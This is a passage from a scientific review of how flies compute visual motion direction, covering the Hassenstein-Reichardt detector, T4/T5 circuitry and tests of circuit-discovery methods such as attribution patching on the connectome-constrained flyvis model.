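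| Connections | Slower bipolar cells contact starburst branches near the cell body and faster ones contact them further out | Provisional: the arrangement has support, but the cell types and their timing during motion are in dispute |
| Connections | Starburst cells inhibit each other in a pattern that suits the size of the eye | Provisional: the wiring differs between mice and rabbits |
| Computation | Null motion triggers inhibition that suppresses the ganglion cell's response | Settled |
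| Computation | Each starburst branch responds best to motion towards its tip | Settled |
| Computation | Bipolar timing, the dendrite's own properties and inhibition combine to produce that preference | Provisional: their shares are unknown and may depend on the stimulus |
| Computation | Ganglion cells can also use the relative timing of excitation and inhibition, without directional starburst branches | Provisional: shown in genetically modified mice |
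| Computation | Excitatory inputs to ganglion cells carry directional signals of their own | Provisional |

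## How the fly detects the direction of motion

Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt published their model of motion detection in insects in 1956, after measuring how a beetle turned as it walked on a spherical maze. More than half a century passed before anyone could examine the small neurons that compute direction. The fly therefore lets us compare an explanation inferred from behaviour with the circuit itself, whereas in the retina biologists built the model after recording from direction-selective cells.

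### Two inputs, a delay and a multiplication

A circuit that extracts direction needs signals from at least two points, a difference in their timing and a nonlinear way of combining them, according to Borst, Haag and Mauss (2019), in *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion*. If it only added the signals, an object would produce the same total response over time in both directions. The Hassenstein-Reichardt detector multiplies them instead. For two neighbouring points, $A$ on the left and $B$ on the right, its output is

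$$R(t) = A(t-\tau)\,B(t) - B(t-\tau)\,A(t)$$

Here $A(t)$ and $B(t)$ are the brightness at each point relative to the background, positive for brighter and negative for darker, and $\tau$ is a delay.

Suppose a spot takes $\tau$ to travel between the points. If it moves right, $A$'s delayed signal arrives as the spot reaches $B$, so the first product is 1. The second product stays at 0 because the spot has already left $A$ when $B$'s delayed signal arrives.

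| Stimulus | First product | Second product | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright spot moves right | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Bright spot moves left | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Dark spot moves right | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Spot moves right and turns from bright to dark | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Spot moves left and turns from bright to dark | 0 | −1 | +1 |

A dark spot gives the same output as a bright one because the product of two negative signals is positive. But if the spot changes from bright to dark as it moves, the output has the wrong sign. The detector therefore predicts the reverse-phi illusion, in which a pattern that swaps light and dark as it moves seems to move backwards. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of the illusion in humans, macaques and flies. Flies shown such a pattern turn in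 the direction opposite to its real motion.

The original model has a filter that smears each signal over time instead of a fixed delay, so it responds to a range of speeds. If stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave drift past, the average output is

$$\bar R \;\propto\; \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi d}{\lambda}\right)\frac{\omega\tau}{1+\omega^2\tau^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the points, $\lambda$ is the width of one light-dark cycle, $\omega$ is $2\pi$ times the number of cycles that pass per second, and $\tau$ is now the filter's time constant. The second factor is largest at $\omega = 1/\tau$, however wide the stripes are. Stripes that are twice as wide must therefore move twice as fast to produce the strongest response for their width. A detector like this doesn't measure speed, which seems a strange property for a motion detector, but Borst and colleagues report that large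 motion-sensitive neurons in the fly match the model's dependence on frequency.

### Finding the cells

Those large neurons are the tangential cells, which biologists identified in the 1970s. Motion in one direction raises their voltage and motion in the opposite direction lowers it, as with the detector's output after the subtraction. But each tangential cell pools signals from a large part of the visual field, so the local detectors had to lie between it and the eye. That region consists of repeated columns, one for each point in the image, and a column in one of its layers contains more than 60 types of cell. Most of these cells were too small to record from with electrodes.

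Researchers solved this problem in fruit flies with genetic methods that let them silence or observe one cell type at a time. Silencing a cell type called L1 weakened the tangential cells' responses to brightening, while silencing L2 weakened their responses to darkening. Like the retina, the fly's motion circuit has separate pathways for brightening (ON) and darkening (OFF).

In 2013, Maisak and colleagues measured calcium in two cell types further along these pathways, T4 and T5. T4 cells responded to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones. Each type has four subtypes. Each subtype responds most strongly to one direction of motion (upward, downward, front-to-back or back-to-front) and sends its signals to a different layer. With T4 silenced, the tangential cells no longer responded to moving bright edges, and the flies no longer turned in response to them. Silencing T5 had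 the same effect for moving dark edges. None of the cells that feed T4 and T5 is direction-selective, so the computation takes place in T4 and T5.

Dividing the cells into four subtypes is partly a simplification. *Visual processing in the fly, from photoreceptors to behavior* notes that the subtypes' preferred directions vary across the visual field. *Populations of local direction–selective cells encode global motion patterns generated by self-motion* divides the cells into six functional subtypes, with average preferences for diagonal motion.

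The model correctly predicted the reverse-phi illusion, but probably for the wrong reason. Its explanation requires multiplying a positive signal from one point by a negative signal from the next, which the circuit can't do if brightening and darkening travel in separate ON and OFF pathways. In experiments described by Borst and colleagues, a brief bright pulse followed by a dark one next to it produced no response in tangential cells, but lasting changes in brightness produced a reversed response. They show that lingering signals about steady brightness could cause the reversal even if the pathways never interact. However, recordings from T4 and T5 by another group suggest that the pathways do interact, though not through the multiplication in the model. *The physiological basis for contrast opponency in motion computation in Drosophila* (Ramos-Traslosheros and Silies, 2021) also reports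 that three of T5's inputs carry information about brightening as well as darkening.

### The same partners in a different order

An electron microscope reconstruction by Shinomiya and colleagues, published in 2019, showed which cells connect to T4 and T5 and where on the dendrite they do so. These are the main inputs:

| Part of the dendrite | T4 | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Side that preferred motion reaches first | Mi9 | Tm9 |
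| Centre | Mi1, Tm3 | Tm1, Tm2, Tm4 |
| Side that null motion reaches first | Mi4, C3, CT1 | CT1 |

The cells in the centre respond quickly and briefly, while Mi9 and Tm9 respond more slowly. All four subtypes of T4 have the same types of input and the same number of synapses from each. Mi9 connects at the bottom and Mi4 at the top of a cell that prefers upward motion, and these positions are reversed in a cell that prefers downward motion. A tool that recovered only which cell types connect would produce identical diagrams for the two cells, even though they signal opposite directions.

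CT1 is a single cell that extends across the whole visual field, but its terminals in each column act independently. A tool that treats every neuron as one component, as a wiring diagram normally does, would merge hundreds of local signals into one.

*Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* credits early partial wiring diagrams with starting a decade of experiments on direction selectivity. These diagrams also encouraged researchers to propose, mistakenly, that Mi1 and Tm3 were the two arms of the Hassenstein-Reichardt detector. More complete reconstructions showed no sign of the offset between them that the detector requires.

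### Amplification, suppression or both

Barlow and Levick's two-slit test can also distinguish their model from the 1956 detector. The null order suppresses the response in their model, while the preferred order should amplify it in the 1956 detector.

Haag, Arenz and colleagues (2016), in *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly*, ran a similar test on flies, using a telescope to aim light at single columns while they measured calcium in T4 cells that prefer upward motion. The preferred order amplified the response at the bottom of the receptive field but not at the top, while the null order suppressed it at the top but not at the bottom. Haag, Mishra and Borst (2017), in *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons*, found the same arrangement in all four subtypes of both T4 and T5.

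The 2016 study proposed a detector with three inputs instead of two:

$$R = \frac{(1+5E)(1+5D)}{1+10S}$$

$D$ is the direct signal from the central column, $E$ is the delayed signal from the enhancing side, which preferred motion reaches first, and $S$ is the delayed signal from the suppressing side, opposite it. If each signal is either 0 or 1, a flash in the centre alone gives 6. An earlier flash on the enhancing side raises this to 36, and an earlier flash on the suppressing side reduces it to about 0.5.

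Haag and colleagues could have missed the suppression if they had used only wide bars. When the bars were 180 degrees wide, single flashes produced almost no response, so there was nothing for the null order to suppress and they saw only amplification. They saw both effects when they used small bars.

The results also depend on which signal is measured. Gruntman, Romani and Reiser (2019), in *The computation of directional selectivity in the Drosophila OFF motion pathway*, measured the voltage of T5 cells with electrodes and found suppression but no amplification. Their recordings from T4 cells, published the year before, had given the same result. When they flashed narrow bars at one position at a time, T4 cells showed fast excitation in the centre and on the side that motion in the preferred direction reaches first, and slower inhibition on the other side.

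They then added these responses together, timed as a moving bar would produce them. The sum was direction-selective, which is impossible in either classical model. Timing changes the peak of the sum, as in the bipolar-timing explanation for starburst cells. The peak is higher when the excitation comes before the slow inhibition than when the two overlap. The sum accounted for about half of the measured selectivity, and a simulated cell with no amplifying mechanism accounted for the rest. In that cell, inhibition opens channels that let excitatory current leak away, which weakens excitation more than subtraction would. Without inhibition, the simulated cell lost its direction selectivity.

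One possible explanation for the conflict is that calcium doesn't rise in proportion to voltage. If it rose with the square of the voltage, two flashes that each raised the voltage by 1 unit, and by 2 units together, would give a calcium signal of 1 for each flash alone and 4 for the pair, which would look like amplification even though the voltages had only added up. But if the voltage reached the same peak whichever flash came first, this effect would inflate the response equally for both orders, and Haag and colleagues saw amplification in only one. Borst and colleagues cite a proposal that the conversion from voltage to calcium also adapts over time, and they leave open whether amplification in the voltage depends on the stimulus.

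### How a neuron can multiply

*A biophysical mechanism for preferred direction enhancement in fly motion vision* proposed how T4 could multiply its inputs without a specialized mechanism. Mi9 is active in the dark and releases glutamate, which inhibits T4. A bright edge moving in the preferred direction affects Mi9's part of the dendrite first, removing this inhibition just before the excitation from Mi1 and Tm3 arrives.

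A simplified version of the equation for the cell's voltage shows why this amplifies the response:

$$V = \frac{50\,g_{\text{exc}}}{g_{\text{exc}} + g_{\text{inh}} + g_{\text{leak}}}\ \text{mV}$$

Each $g$ is a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through one set of channels, and $V$ is measured from the level towards which inhibition and leakage pull the cell. If $g_{\text{leak}}$ and $g_{\text{inh}}$ are both 1, excitation of 0.5 produces 10 mV. Removing the inhibition without any excitation leaves $V$ at 0. Doing both produces 16.7 mV, more than the sum of the separate effects.

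Groschner, Malis and colleagues tested this in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron* (2022) by recording the voltage of T4 and five types of input cell. Mi9's voltage dropped quickly when its part of the image became brighter. If the proposal is right, T4's input resistance (the change in voltage that a given current produces) should rise just before the cell responds. It rose to about 147% of its starting value when a bright edge moved in the preferred direction, but did not rise for null motion or dark edges.

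The researchers then reduced T4's production of the receptor through which glutamate inhibits it. Motion 60 degrees away from the preferred direction produced 73% of the peak response in normal cells and 90% in the altered cells, so the altered cells distinguished directions less sharply. Flies with the same change in both T4 and T5 turned too strongly in response to moving bright edges, but not dark ones, and could no longer keep a dark bar in front of them as they walked.

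This is good evidence that release from inhibition sharpens T4's tuning. It doesn't show that the original voltage recordings were wrong, because Gruntman and colleagues flashed narrow bars while Groschner and colleagues used moving edges. The mechanism also doesn't explain T5's tuning, because Tm9, which takes Mi9's place in the T5 circuit, excites T5 instead of inhibiting it.

It is also unclear which cells supply the inhibition that suppresses null motion. Mi4 is an obvious candidate, but silencing it in real flies did not reduce T4's direction selectivity, perhaps because C3 or CT1 can compensate. In a simulation based on the wiring, however, removing Mi4 severely weakened that selectivity (Xie, Ren and colleagues, 2025, *Visual Function Profiles via Multi-Path Aggregation Reveal Neuron-Level Responses*). *Inhibitory columnar feedback neurons are involved in motion processing in Drosophila*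 reports that blocking C2 and C3, which send inhibition back to cells upstream of T4 and T5, also affects the direction selectivity of both T4 and T5.

### How much of the 1956 model survives

The model has proved a good description of what the circuit computes. The fly compares neighbouring points at different times, and the model correctly predicted the responses of cells that nobody had yet found. The fly also subtracts signals for opposite directions, as the model proposed. T4 and T5 cells excite tangential cells in one layer and also excite inhibitory LPi neurons, which suppress the tangential cells in the layer for the opposite direction. Silencing LPi neurons removed the tangential cells' negative response to motion in the null direction but left their positive response to motion in the preferred direction intact.

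However, the fly's procedure uses at least three inputs to each detector instead of the model's two, and subtracts after the local detectors instead of inside each one. The subtraction also seems to serve a different purpose. In the model, it corrects detectors that respond almost as strongly to null motion as to preferred motion. T4 and T5 hardly respond to null motion, and Borst and colleagues argue that the subtraction instead helps tangential cells ignore patterns that contain opposite directions of motion, such as the expanding scene a fly sees as it moves forwards.

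A simulation by Haag and colleagues helps to explain why decades of recordings from tangential cells did not reveal these differences. They compared a detector that both amplifies and suppresses with one that only amplifies and one that only suppresses. The local detectors behaved very differently, but after the subtraction, the simulated tangential cells responded to moving stripes in much the same way. Recordings from tangential cells were therefore consistent with several models, and researchers had to record from T4 to choose between them.

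### Predicting what unrecorded cells do

Biologists knew what the motion circuit computes before they had its wiring diagram. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) tried to do the reverse and infer function from wiring. The complete map of a fly's optic lobe contains about 40,000 neurons, and physiologists had recorded visual responses from fewer than 20% of the more than 200 cell types that lie entirely within the lobe.

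Seung studied three types of Dm3 cell, which nobody had recorded from. Their strongest input comes from Tm1 cells, and there is one Tm1 cell for each point of the eye's hexagonal grid. Since each Tm1 cell responds to a small spot at a known position, Seung could predict a Dm3 cell's receptive field by marking the positions of the Tm1 cells that connect to it. The marked areas were typically about four times as long as wide, and each type's areas ran along a different axis of the grid. Seung therefore predicted that each type responds best to dark bars or edges at one orientation. The same method predicted elongated receptive fields for three TmY types, each roughly at right angles to the receptive fields of one Dm3 type.

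Other predictions depend on longer pathways, and Seung acknowledges that they are less certain. Dm3 cells appear to inhibit cells that prefer other orientations, which should sharpen their tuning, and TmY cells appear to excite others of the same type, which could help the fly see interrupted contours. If the longer excitatory pathways are strong enough to activate a cell by themselves, its receptive field will be longer than predicted. A cell type called LC10ev might respond to corners if it needs input from two TmY types at once, or to either orientation if one is enough. Which it does depends on a threshold that, as in the two-lamp circuit, can't be determined from the wiring.

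The closest work to a follow-up is *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (Liew, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a whole fly brain and found orientation selectivity in all six of Seung's cell types. The prediction therefore holds in simulation when the rest of the network is active, but this is not an independent test because the simulation also derives its responses from a connectome. The simulation also failed on T4 and T5, the only cells for which Liew and colleagues cite direct physiological evidence of orientation selectivity. Most of these cells were almost silent, probably because the stimulus bars did not move.

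Other neurons provide better evidence for the general approach. *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation* predicted the receptive fields of two cell types, ER4d and ER2, and then tested the predictions with calcium imaging. As predicted, the ER4d fields were tall and narrow, at about 76 by 31 degrees, and the ER2 fields were shorter, at about 59 by 30 degrees. Such predictions may be easier in vision, where each column corresponds to a known point in space. *Connectomes*, a review, finds that wiring diagrams for the other senses have more often confirmed existing models than produced unexpected ones.

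### An answer key for the fly

| What a tool should recover | How sure it is |
|---|---|
| T4 and T5 are the first direction-selective cells, for bright and dark edges respectively | Settled |
| T4 and T5 each send signals to four layers with different preferred directions | Settled, but the preferences vary across the eye and the number of functional subtypes is in dispute |
| The main input types and their order along the dendrite | Settled |
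| LPi neurons carry out the subtraction between opposite directions | Well supported by recording and silencing |
| Offset inhibition suppresses responses to null motion | Well supported, but the contribution of each inhibitory cell type is unclear |
| Release from Mi9's inhibition sharpens T4's tuning | Well supported; T5 must work differently |
| Preferred motion amplifies the response | Seen in calcium, disputed in voltage |
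| Contrast reversal inverts the motion signal | The effect is settled and its cause is not |
| Dm3 and the three TmY types are selective for orientation | A prediction without a physiological test |

A benchmark would have to state which signal the tool receives, because a report of amplification could be correct for calcium and incorrect for voltage. It should include recordings from T4 or T5 as well as from tangential cells.

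## Circuit-discovery methods tested on a model of the fly's visual system

Flyvis is a simulated network of the fly's visual system, and its units have the names and connections of neurons in the fly's connectome. Researchers can patch every connection in its motion circuit and compute gradients, neither of which is possible in a living fly. Many of its parameters come from training, so nobody knows in advance how it detects motion.

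### How flyvis is built and trained

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, combined electron microscope reconstructions into a wiring diagram of 64 cell types and repeated it across 721 columns. The resulting network has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The voltage $V_i$ of neuron $i$ follows

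$$\tau_i \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V_i^{\text{rest}} + e_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\sigma_{ij}\,N_{ij}\,[V_j]_+$$

Here $e_i$ is the light signal, which only photoreceptors receive, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. $N_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, and $\sigma_{ij}$ is $+1$ for excitation and $-1$ for inhibition. The researchers took the synapse counts from the connectome and inferred most of the signs from gene expression, then kept both fixed.

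Training sets the remaining parameters. Neurons of the same type share a time constant $\tau$ and a resting voltage $V^{\text{rest}}$. The strength of a single synapse, $\alpha$, is the same for every connection from one cell type to another, and there are 604 such connection classes. Since the model treats the two sets of CT1 terminals as separate types, it has 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 strengths, for a total of 734 free parameters. A network of this size with arbitrary connections would have about 2.2 billion free parameters.

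Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed at which each part of an image moves, in clips from the animated film *Sintel*. A small decoder converts the activity of 34 cell types into the estimate. The decoder receives activity from only one moment at a time, so the simulated neurons have to detect the motion. The researchers trained 50 models with the same wiring and used no recordings from flies.

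### How well the models match the fly

Lappalainen and colleagues then compared the models with recordings from 26 published studies. The models' median prediction was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference for brightening or darkening was known from experiments. The models also correctly predicted that T4 prefers bright edges, that T5 prefers dark ones, and that the cells providing input to T4 and T5 are not direction selective. In the dispute over amplification, the simulated voltages agreed with the voltage recordings. Both showed suppression of responses to motion in the null direction but no amplification of responses to motion in the preferred direction.

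The score of 32 out of 32 is weak evidence that training improved the model, because models with the fly's wiring and random parameters also predicted these preferences accurately. The models with random parameters predicted direction selectivity poorly, so it is a better test of the trained parameters.

Training didn't always produce the right direction. T4c cells prefer upward motion in the fly, but in the 50 models they fell into three groups:

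| T4c cells in the model | Average error on the optic flow task |
|---|---|
| Prefer upward motion, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Prefer downward motion | 5.316 |
| Have no preference | 5.357 |

The upward and downward groups differed in the cells Mi4 and Mi9, which inhibit T4 from opposite sides. In the fly, Mi4 prefers brightening and Mi9 prefers darkening. In the downward group, these preferences were swapped, which reversed the direction T4c detected without any change to the wiring.

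### Replacing every connection in turn

Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, used ten of these models to test circuit-discovery methods. For each of the 604 connection classes, Dhawan replaced the current it carries and measured the effect on the output:

$$e_j = \frac{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\setminus j}}{M_{\text{clean}}}$$

$M_{\text{clean}}$ is the intact model's motion output at the centre of its visual field, and $M_{\setminus j}$ is the same output after the replacement. The effect is 0 if the output doesn't change and 1 if it disappears. Testing each connection separately gives a complete list of single effects, so a tool can't be penalised for finding an important connection that the researchers had overlooked.

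The main behaviour was the response to drifting stripes. Dhawan also tested the response to stripes that swap light and dark at every step. Swapping equal stripes is the same as moving the pattern by half a cycle, so these stripes actually drift backwards. In six of the ten models, the response to them was at most about 2% as large as the main response, which makes effects on this behaviour harder to measure.

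The result of an ablation depends on what takes the place of the missing current. Dhawan compared three choices:

- nothing, which removes the connection completely
- a constant current, equal to the connection's average in six other clips
- the changing current that the connection carries during the other behaviour

On average, only five to seven of the 20 connections with the largest effects stayed in the top 20 under all three choices of replacement. A list of the most important connections therefore means little unless the replacement used is also reported.

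### Attribution patching

Activation patching requires a separate run of the network for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the results from a single gradient calculation, by multiplying the change that a patch would make to each component by the output's gradient with respect to that component. Edge attribution patching does this for connections. In flyvis, the estimated change in output is

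$$\sum_t g_t\,(c_t - r_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the current through the connection at moment $t$, $r_t$ is its replacement, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the current that the receiving neuron gets. (A class contains many connections, so the full sum also runs over all the receiving neurons.) The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate all the way from the original current to the replacement.

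Suppose connection A carries a current of 12 at one moment and 8 at the next, connection B carries 6 and then 0, and the gradients at the two moments are 3 and 1.

| Replacement | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3×12 + 1×8 = 44 | 3×6 + 1×0 = 18 |
| The connection's average (10 for A, 3 for B) | 3×2 − 1×2 = 4 | 3×3 − 1×3 = 6 |

A matters more than B when the connections are removed, because most of A's current is constant and removal takes that away too. B matters more when the current is replaced with its average, because B's current varies more. Both rankings are valid, but a tool that estimates the effect of removal will score poorly if the researcher checks it against average replacement.

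Dhawan also tested integrated gradients. This version scales all 604 connections together from the replacement currents to their full strength, and adds up the gradients at 20 points along the way.

### How the tools scored

For both AUROC and precision, the circuit was defined as the 20 connections with the largest true effects. Precision was calculated over the 20 connections that each tool ranked highest.

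| Tool | Estimate made for | Checked against | Rank correlation, main behaviour | Rank correlation, backward stripes | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | Removal | Removal | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.927 | 0.50 |
| Edge attribution patching | Removal | Average | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.933 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | Average | Average | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.970 | 0.66 |
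| Integrated gradients | Removal | Removal | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.936 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | Removal | Average | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.918 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | Average | Average | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.947 | 0.51 |

With average replacement as the ground truth, patching estimates made for that replacement had an AUROC of 0.970 and a rank correlation of 0.872 over both behaviours. Estimates made for removal had an AUROC of 0.933 but a rank correlation of only 0.126, so they still identified many of the strongest connections but were almost useless for ranking the effects.

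When Dhawan considered only connections with large true effects, the mismatched estimates still had a correlation of 0.132, compared with 0.783 for the matched ones. Repeated measurements of the true effects had rank correlations above 0.98 with each other. Random variation among connections with almost no effect therefore doesn't explain the low correlation.

The AUROC overstates how well the tools work, as it did for the microprocessor's rare links. Even at an AUROC of 0.970, an average connection in the true top 20 ranks below about 18 connections from outside it. The best version of patching placed about 13 of the true top 20 in its own top 20, and the mismatched version placed about 10. A random choice of 20 would include fewer than one, so both versions are useful for deciding which connections to test, but they can't replace the tests.

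Integrated gradients ranked the effects less accurately than the plain gradient, although it was designed to correct the plain gradient's errors. This is probably because its path changes every connection at once, which puts the whole network in states far from normal. The true effects come from changing one connection while leaving the rest intact, and the plain gradient approximates this more closely.

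Dhawan had expected the tools to fail. The analysis scripts included a prediction that the tools' AUROC for backward stripes would be at most 0.75 in at least six of the ten models, but it averaged 0.94 to 0.95. The good scores are therefore unlikely to come from an analyst steering the tools towards success.

All of these scores measure agreement with interventions on the model, not on the animal. Mi4 was among the ten most influential cell types in all ten models, and Lappalainen and colleagues found that the timing of its inhibition was the main source of T4's direction selectivity in their best models. But silencing Mi4 in real flies did not reduce that selectivity. A tool could therefore correctly identify Mi4 as essential in the model even if it is not essential in the fly.

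The models also fail to reproduce some of the fly's behaviour. Flies turn when they see certain stationary patterns of gradually changing brightness, and this response depends largely on T4 and T5. Dhawan showed the models such a pattern and its mirror image, and none of the 50 gave the fly's response to both.

### Sufficient circuits with no input

Dhawan tested which sets of connections can produce the behaviour together, because a list of single effects doesn't show this. For each set, Dhawan ablated all the other connections and showed the model eight clips of moving stripes. A clip counted as a success if the reported direction was within 45 degrees of the intact model's, the size of the response was between half and double the original, and the network's overall activity stayed within bounds. A set was sufficient if it succeeded on at least six clips. A greedy search built each set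 by repeatedly adding the connection that improved the score most.

When the ablated connections were set to zero, the search found no sufficient set of up to 60 connections in any of the ten models. Adding connections in order of their true individual effects didn't produce a compact circuit either, since it took a median of 320 of the 604 connections to pass the sufficiency test.

By contrast, when each ablated connection carried its own average current from the clip being shown, the search found sufficient sets in 16 of 20 cases. The median set had 4.5 connections, so it looked as if a handful of connections could detect motion.

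This was impossible for 13 of the 16 sets, because they contained no path from a photoreceptor to a cell that the decoder reads. No signal about the image could reach the output through the connections that Dhawan had kept, so the information came from the replacement currents. A connection's average current differs between a clip of upward motion and a clip of downward motion, so the hundreds of supposedly ablated connections still carried information about which clip was playing.

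The success score alone would not have revealed the error, because these circuits did reproduce the model's output. The check that revealed it requires only a list of connections, not knowledge of what the cells do. To avoid this leak, Dhawan used averages from other clips as the main ground truth for the attribution tests.

The leak also made the tools appear to have trouble detecting inhibition. When Dhawan used averages from the same clip as the ground truth, 56% of the strong connections that integrated gradients missed were inhibitory, as were 63% of those that attribution patching missed. With averages from other clips and matched estimates, the figures fell to 44% and 50%. Between 43% and 46% of all the strong connections were inhibitory, so there was no longer clear evidence that the tools missed inhibitory connections more often than excitatory ones.

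An earlier version of the sufficiency test had a different fault, which was that it set no upper limit on the output. It accepted any set of connections that kept more than 80% of the original output on one clip, and the search found sets of two to eight connections that passed. But removing most of a network can greatly amplify its output, and in some cases the output was more than 1,000 times too large. The same sets succeeded on no more than two of the eight clips in the later test.

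### Different circuits in models with the same wiring

Dhawan next looked for circuits made of whole cell types, using all 50 models. The decoder takes input from 34 cell types, so silencing most of them would disrupt it even if the motion circuit still worked. Dhawan therefore ignored the decoder and measured the eight subtypes of T4 and T5 directly. A subtype passed if it kept at least half of its direction selectivity index and its preferred direction shifted by at most 45 degrees. A set of cell types met the criterion if at least six of the eight subtypes passed.

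The obvious candidate was the pathway that biologists have mapped in the fly: the photoreceptors, the cells that relay their signals, the main inputs to T4 and T5, and T4 and T5 themselves. Four of the 50 models met the criterion with only these 32 cell types active. Dhawan had predicted that at least seven of the first ten models would meet it, but only one did.

This doesn't show that biologists have identified the wrong pathway. In 35 models, their pathway scored higher than all 20 random sets of the same size, nearly all of which scored zero. Silencing the other cell types also removes any constant current they supply, which T4 and T5 may need to stay in their normal working range even if it carries no information about motion.

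A greedy search did better. It started with T4, T5, the photoreceptors and their relay cells, then added up to 15 more cell types. It met the criterion in 25 of the 50 models, after a median of seven additions. All 25 sets included Mi1, which is part of the known pathway, and 23 also included TmY15, which is not part of it. The frequent inclusion of TmY15 could be a lead for a biological experiment or just a common product of this kind of training.

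Which sets counted as successful also depended on the criterion. Dhawan examined six of the successful sets more closely and also required the difference between preferred and null responses to stay between half and double its original size, and only two still passed.

A set could also pass by preserving a preference that the fly doesn't have, because the criterion compared each subtype with the same subtype in the intact model. Of the 400 T4 and T5 subtypes in the 50 models, only 190 preferred a direction within 45 degrees of the fly's, where random preferences would give about 100. The better results from 2024 don't contradict this, because they came mainly from the models that performed best on the task. In the ten top-ranked models, 51 of the 80 subtypes were correct when Dhawan measured them with moving edges. Garcia-Duran and colleagues made a model with correct preferences in every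 subtype by combining weights from two of the trained models.

Silencing all eight T4 and T5 subtypes reduced the score to two clips or fewer in 40 of the 50 models, but two models still passed the six-clip test without them. Like the crab's rhythm circuit, flyvis shows degeneracy, since models with the same wiring perform the task in different ways. This adds to the problem that Méloux and colleagues found within a single XOR network. A benchmark based on flyvis would need a separate answer for each of the 50 models, and a tool tested on only one of them could do well or badly by chance.

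### Choosing the model that matches the fly

Lappalainen and colleagues found that models with lower task error also better predicted the direction selectivity of T4, T5 and their inputs, with a correlation of 0.60. They suggested that task error could help identify the models most likely to be accurate.

Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii (2026), in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, tested this idea by training new sets of models under nominally identical conditions. The new models performed the task about equally well, but the group with the lowest error did not reliably have the fly's tuning. Small changes in the error were enough to reorder the groups. This is plausible because, in the original results for T4c, the group that preferred upward motion outperformed the one that preferred downward motion by only 0.4%.

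Recording from a few neurons may be a better way to choose. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) develops a theory of the range of solutions that remain when researchers know a network's wiring but not the properties of its neurons. According to Dhawan's account, the wiring often leaves the activity undetermined, but recordings from a small, well-chosen set of neurons can determine it. In Flyvis, for example, selecting the models in which T4c prefers upward motion also selects those in which Mi4 and Mi9 have the correct preferences.

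Wiring also constrains neurons' activity more when it is sparse. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognize handwritten digits, then trained new networks that had the same connections but had to learn their strengths. The median correlation between the activity of matching neurons was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80% did. If the new networks also received noisy estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. Flyvis probably falls between the networks with no estimates and those with noisy ones, because synapse counts reveal the relative strengths of connections within a class but not between classes.

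### Whether the fly's wiring makes a difference

The names of the cells in flyvis would mean little if a network with scrambled wiring behaved the same way. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, compared flyvis with rewired versions on a simpler task, reporting the direction of a moving edge. At first, the fly's wiring seemed much better, with an error of 0.514 after five training steps, compared with 0.698 for a randomly wired network.

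That comparison was unfair because both networks started with parameters already trained on the fly's wiring. When both started from the same random parameters, the difference in error almost vanished. The random network had also been more active, but this difference disappeared when Dhiman rewired the connections while keeping each neuron's number of inputs and outputs the same.

The study shows that a poor control can easily create an apparent benefit, but it doesn't show that the wiring is unimportant. Dhiman trained the networks for at most ten steps, while the released flyvis models were trained for 250,000. The rewiring that preserved the number of connections also left at least two-thirds of the fly's wiring intact, because it made 250,000 swaps, each changing two of the 1.5 million connections.

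A network can perform the task without the fly's wiring. Dhawan trained ordinary convolutional networks on the same film, and even those with no more parameters than flyvis and its decoder had slightly lower error than flyvis. The wiring matters more for predicting what particular cells do. In fully trained models, Lappalainen and colleagues got poor predictions when they specified only which cell types connect. Specifying which individual cells connect was enough to predict how strongly cells favour one direction, but predicting which direction they favour also required the synapse counts.

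Garcia-Duran and colleagues tested an explanation of flyvis's computation rather than its wiring. They trained a decoder to predict from the model's T4 and T5 activity whether an approaching object would hit the observer, then designed surface patterns that made the decoder miss collisions. These patterns reversed the sign of the motion signal that a Hassenstein-Reichardt detector would compute from the image. To test whether this reversal caused the errors, they designed new patterns without using the network, aiming only to reverse that signal, and the decoder missed collisions again. This is good evidence that the model relies on the kind of correlation Hassenstein and Reichardt described in 1956, although it doesn't identify which connections compute it.

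### Recovering a known circuit from a walking model

FlyHack measured the effect of each connection but had no independently established circuit to find. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover a known circuit from a different model, which simulates 4,604 neurons in the fly's nerve cord and produces a walking rhythm. Pugliese and colleagues had already reduced the model to 148 neurons. The search has to keep 145 of these, the neuron that receives the stimulus and the 144 motor neurons that produce the output, so the task is to find the other three among 4,459 candidates.

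Mahdavi and colleagues removed large groups of neurons at once. If the rhythm survived, they discarded the whole group, and if it failed, they split the group and tested the parts. This method found exactly the published circuit in three of seven runs and different circuits of the same size in two more. Searches that reached 148 neurons needed between 66 and 97 tests, far fewer than testing each candidate separately would require.

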